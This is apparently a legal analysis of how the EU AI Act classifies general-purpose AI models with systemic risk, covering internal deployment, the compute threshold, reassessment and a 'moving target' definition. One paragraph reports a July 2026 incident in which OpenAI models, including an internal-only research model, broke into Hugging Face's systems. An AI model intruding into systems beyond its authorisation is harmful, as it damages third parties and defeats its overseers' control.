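The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A laboratory prototype therefore can't be one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, so it doesn't raise the threshold for high-impact capabilities, however capable it is.

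Some developers use unreleased models in their ordinary business, not only as prototypes. According to the European Commission, a company can place a model on the market just by using it internally, at least when products or services that it supplies to others in the Union depend on the model, or when the model's use affects the rights of people there. Recital 97 concerns models that a provider builds into its own systems. According to the Commission's older question-and-answer page, the recital's exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

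That condition looks circular for a very strong internal model. The model has systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose AI model with high-impact capabilities, but the exclusion in Article 3(63) depends on whether it is already on the market. Looking first at what the company does with the model avoids the circularity. If the company only studies and improves the model, the exclusion applies. If it already uses the model in its business, the exclusion is much harder to invoke, and the compute presumption can then establish that the model has high-impact capabilities.

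*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) makes a broader case for covering internal use. Under Article 3(11), "putting into service" an AI system includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union. Article 3(10) requires a "commercial activity", a term that the EU's law on products linked to deforestation defines to include use in a trader's own business. The paper would still exclude testing before internal deployment and models that a company develops and deploys solely for scientific research. It also acknowledges that the Act, unlike California's Senate Bill 53, does not clearly mention internal deployment.

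This question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house. The label "research model" does not decide whether the Act applies, because the exclusion depends on how a company uses the model.

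An internal model can create duties for its provider without raising the threshold for other models. It is better to include such a model in the reference set only when the Commission has reliable results for it. If secret results counted, a company could build a much stronger model in its laboratory and then argue that its public model no longer matched the most advanced ones, and competitors couldn't check the claim. The word "recorded" in Article 3(64) supports this limit.

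A model with restricted access is an easier case. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected, vetted partners. Supplying a model to only a few businesses still counts as supply, so the model is on the Union market if any of them use it commercially there. If all the partners were in the United States, Anthropic might have no duties under the Act for that model. The model could still belong in the reference set, because Article 3(64) does not limit the comparison to models on the Union market and commercial use abroad does not count as prototyping.

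### Can a model lose its status?

Under the definition alone, the former leader in the table would lose its high-impact capabilities within a year. The compute presumption prevents this in practice, because the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't fall over time. If the threshold is still 10^25 operations in 2030, the Act will still presume that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 in 2024 has high-impact capabilities, no matter how many others have overtaken it.

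The provider could try to rebut the presumption, but Article 52(2) lets it present arguments only "with its notification", which it has usually submitted by the time other models overtake its own. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, if the Commission accepts a provider's arguments and the facts later change, it can reverse its decision and put the model back in the systemic-risk category. The Guidelines describe no similar procedure for removing a model that belonged in the category at first but has since fallen behind.

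Such a provider could still argue that its model has left the category. Article 51(1)(a) includes a model if it "has" high-impact capabilities, and the present tense suggests that the status ends when the model no longer has them. But a provider that stopped its safety work on this basis would be acting against a legal presumption, and could be fined if the Commission disagreed. It would be much safer to ask the Commission first, even though Article 52 doesn't provide for such a request.

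Article 52 allows for reassessment when the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* reproduces the rule in paragraph 5. The provider can submit a reasoned request at the earliest six months after the designation, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. The Commission must take the request into account and may decide to reassess the model. If it then keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

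If the Commission designated a model for its capabilities, progress by competitors should count as a new reason to reassess the designation. If the leading models improve by 15 points a year, they gain 7.5 points in the first six months. A model that was level with them at designation would then be outside a 5-point tolerance but still within a 10-point one. Competitors' progress changes little for a model designated for its reach, as long as its number of users stays the same.

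A provider has an express right to request reassessment if the Commission designated its model, but not if the model entered the category automatically. This difference is hard to justify. It may reflect an assumption that models above the compute threshold would remain among the most advanced for as long as people used them, but newer models have overtaken some that are still in use.

The list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires does not solve this problem. The Commission must keep the list up to date, so it should remove a model that has lost its status. But the list only records status, and the article gives no test for removing a model. The list would also be a poor guide to the reference set, since it should include models that others have long overtaken and models designated for their reach. It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list yet.

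### Raising the compute threshold

A change in the compute threshold would be the most direct way for models to lose their systemic-risk status. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the presumption would stop applying at once to every model between the old and new thresholds, including models with unchanged risks and millions of users. A model below the new threshold could in theory remain covered by matching the most advanced models, but the Commission does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or comply with the safety and security duties unless it has designated their models.

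Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to adjust the threshold when "necessary", but technical progress can be a reason to lower it or to raise it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering that level. But the leading developers also use more and more computation, so the threshold has to rise if the aim is to cover only their models. The Commission has chosen the second aim, since it wants the threshold to continue "to single out the most advanced models". It has also mentioned adding further thresholds, which could cover efficient models that use little computation.

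The Commission has been slow to act. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. It gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether they would have to wait until after 2026.

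Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the 10^25 threshold but that the Commission had not committed to one. He described the threshold as based on technology from two and a half years earlier and expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. As of late 2026, the threshold is unchanged, and there is no public sign that a delegated act to change it has been proposed or adopted.

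If the compute threshold is raised late, providers of older models that may still be dangerous keep their duties in the meantime. But the threshold also covers new models that are far less capable than the best, and their providers then have to contest the presumption that these models have high-impact capabilities.

### Can a risk stop being specific?

A model's systemic-risk status and the specificity of its risks can change independently. A provider no longer has any duties under Article 55 for a model that loses this status. If a risk stops being specific to high-impact capabilities, however, every provider may be able to stop addressing it, including the provider of the newest and strongest model.

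Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading model enables 40 serious network intrusions a year per million users and the best weaker model enables 10. On the risk-increase reading, the risk qualifies because it is four times as high with the leading model. A year later, the best weaker model enables 40. If the new leading model enables 160, the ratio is still four and the risk still qualifies. If the new leading model enables only 44, the ratio is 1.1 and the risk no longer qualifies, even though this model is more dangerous than the previous leader, whose provider had to assess the risk.

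A risk therefore stays specific to the most advanced models only if it keeps growing with capability. The risk of cyberattacks plausibly does, because each improvement can help attackers break into better-defended networks. With sexualised images, weaker models may already be enough to cause most of the harm, so the risk is less likely to keep growing.

The other readings give different results for the leading model, which enables 44 intrusions. On the presence reading, the risk still qualifies because the model can still carry out intrusions. On the exclusive reading, the risk never qualified because the weaker model already enabled 10. On the causal reading, most of the risk no longer qualifies, because a model with last year's capabilities, which are no longer particularly high, would enable 40 of the 44 intrusions.

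Whether a risk remains specific to high-impact capabilities also depends on whether the most advanced models have kept improving. If they have, a skill that weaker models acquire has fallen below the level of high-impact capabilities. If they have not, a model that catches up in that skill has reached their level. The risk can then remain specific to high-impact capabilities even though more models pose it, because Article 3(65) refers to capabilities. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's Guidelines blurs this by describing systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A provider might use that wording to argue that a risk is not systemic if any model outside the leading group poses it.

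The compute presumption applies to a model's capabilities, so it protects the model's status but does not establish that a particular risk is specific to those capabilities. A provider can therefore drop a risk without a decision from the Commission. It will regularly have occasion to do so because, under paragraph 24 of the Guidelines, risk assessment continues throughout a model's lifecycle, with more thorough work at intervals and before important decisions.

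Signatories of the Code must keep assessing the four specified risks no matter how many weaker models catch up, but this requirement does not extend to other risks, such as large-scale discrimination.

The European Commission's reference to society adapting suggests that it would be reasonable to drop a risk once society has adapted to it. For example, if software companies have fixed the flaws that models with a certain level of skill can exploit, the probability of harm has fallen, and so has the risk as Article 3(2) defines it. The arrival of more models with that skill doesn't show that anyone has adapted, and may mean only that more attackers have access to it.

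### The moving target

Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". When new models overtake older ones, the older models lose their classification, even though their risks and uses have not changed. If progress stalls, they add, it becomes "entirely fuzzy" which models count as the most advanced. They think the Digital Services Act is better prepared for the future, since an old platform keeps its duties as long as it has enough users.

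The argument that models lose systemic-risk status when more advanced ones appear is right about the definition but overstates the present effect, because the compute presumption keeps older models classified as posing systemic risk. The argument would be much more accurate if the Commission raised the compute threshold without preserving the status of models that fell below it. The greater danger at present is that risks will stop being specific to high-impact capabilities, which nothing in the Act prevents.

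A pause in progress would also do less damage than they suggest, as long as the Commission stated a tolerance. If the top score stayed at 167 for a year while others improved, more models would come within 5 or 10 points of it. The set would grow, but it would still be clear which models belonged to it. Without a stated tolerance, providers would argue over tiny differences in test results, as they could when progress is fast.

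One reason to accept a definition that shifts with the most advanced models is that the newest models are the least understood. The European Commission notes that they may pose "novel risks" because they push the state of the art. People have used older models for years and know many of their faults, and defenders have had time to respond to them. If safety experts are scarce, it makes sense for most of them to work on the newest models.

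This argument is convincing for dangers from new capabilities but weak for harm caused by dependence on a model. A cheap model may gain users after newer models surpass it, as companies build it into more products. If the provider's duties ended, it would no longer have to report serious incidents under Article 55, and the AI Office could lose information just as the model became more widely used.

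A moving comparison also keeps the group of regulated providers small, in line with the 5 to 15 that the chairs of the Code estimated. In 2025, the European Commission wrote that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. Under the fixed compute threshold, however, old models stay covered as new ones are added. Bertuzzi expected tens of models in 2026. These could come from a few companies, but they would still require far more assessments than a comparison with the current leaders would.

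### What could replace a moving comparison?

Lawmakers could set a fixed level of capability, let a model keep its status once acquired, or have the Commission publish the reference set at regular intervals. These options differ in how they treat old models and old risks.

| Approach | Former leader with unchanged risks | Risk that weaker models come to share | Number of models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
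| Moving comparison | Drops out | May stop qualifying | Stays fairly small |
| Fixed capability level | Stays | Keeps qualifying if it requires that level | Grows quickly |
| Lasting status | Stays | May stop qualifying | Grows more slowly |
| Periodic official list | Drops out at an update | May stop qualifying at an update | Stays fairly small |

Of these options, only a fixed level deals with both problems. Suppose the law defined high-impact capabilities as a score of 150 or more on an agreed index. GPT-5 would stay in the category permanently. A risk that requires that level of ability would also remain specific to high-impact capabilities even after a hundred models had reached that level, because all of them would have such capabilities.

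But a hundred models would then have the strictest duties. The best open-weight models would probably pass the line within about half a year of the first closed model, followed by ordinary commercial ones. Lawmakers would also have to justify setting the line at 150 rather than 148, the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. A level tied to a dangerous ability, such as taking over a company network without human help, would be easier to defend. That level would need regular review as defences improved. Adopting it would also require amending Article 3(64), because the Commission's power under Article 51(3) covers thresholds and benchmarks but not definitions.

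Lasting status is close to what the compute presumption already produces. It protects the users of an old model, but it can treat equal models differently. The provider of a model that led with 150 points in August 2025 would keep its duties, while the provider of a model released with 150 points in September 2026 would have none, even if both models had the same capabilities and number of users. To keep obsolete models from filling the category, every provider could have the right to request a reassessment, which Article 52(5) now gives only to providers of designated models. The Commission should then assess whether the risk has fallen, not just whether other models have improved.

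Even so, an old model could keep its status while its provider had very little to assess, because the model's risks might no longer be specific to advanced capabilities. Lawmakers could prevent this by also fixing the baseline, so that the provider keeps comparing its model with the weaker models that existed when its own entered the category. If the model's cyber risk was four times the baseline at that point, later progress by weaker models would not remove the risk from the assessment, but better defences still could.

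A periodic list of reference models would require the least legal change. The Commission could name the current leading models and a tolerance in its Guidelines every six months. The list would not bind the Court of Justice, companies would lobby over which models it included, and the leaders might gain 7.5 points before the next update. But a provider deciding whether to contest the compute presumption would at least know which models its own had to fall short of.
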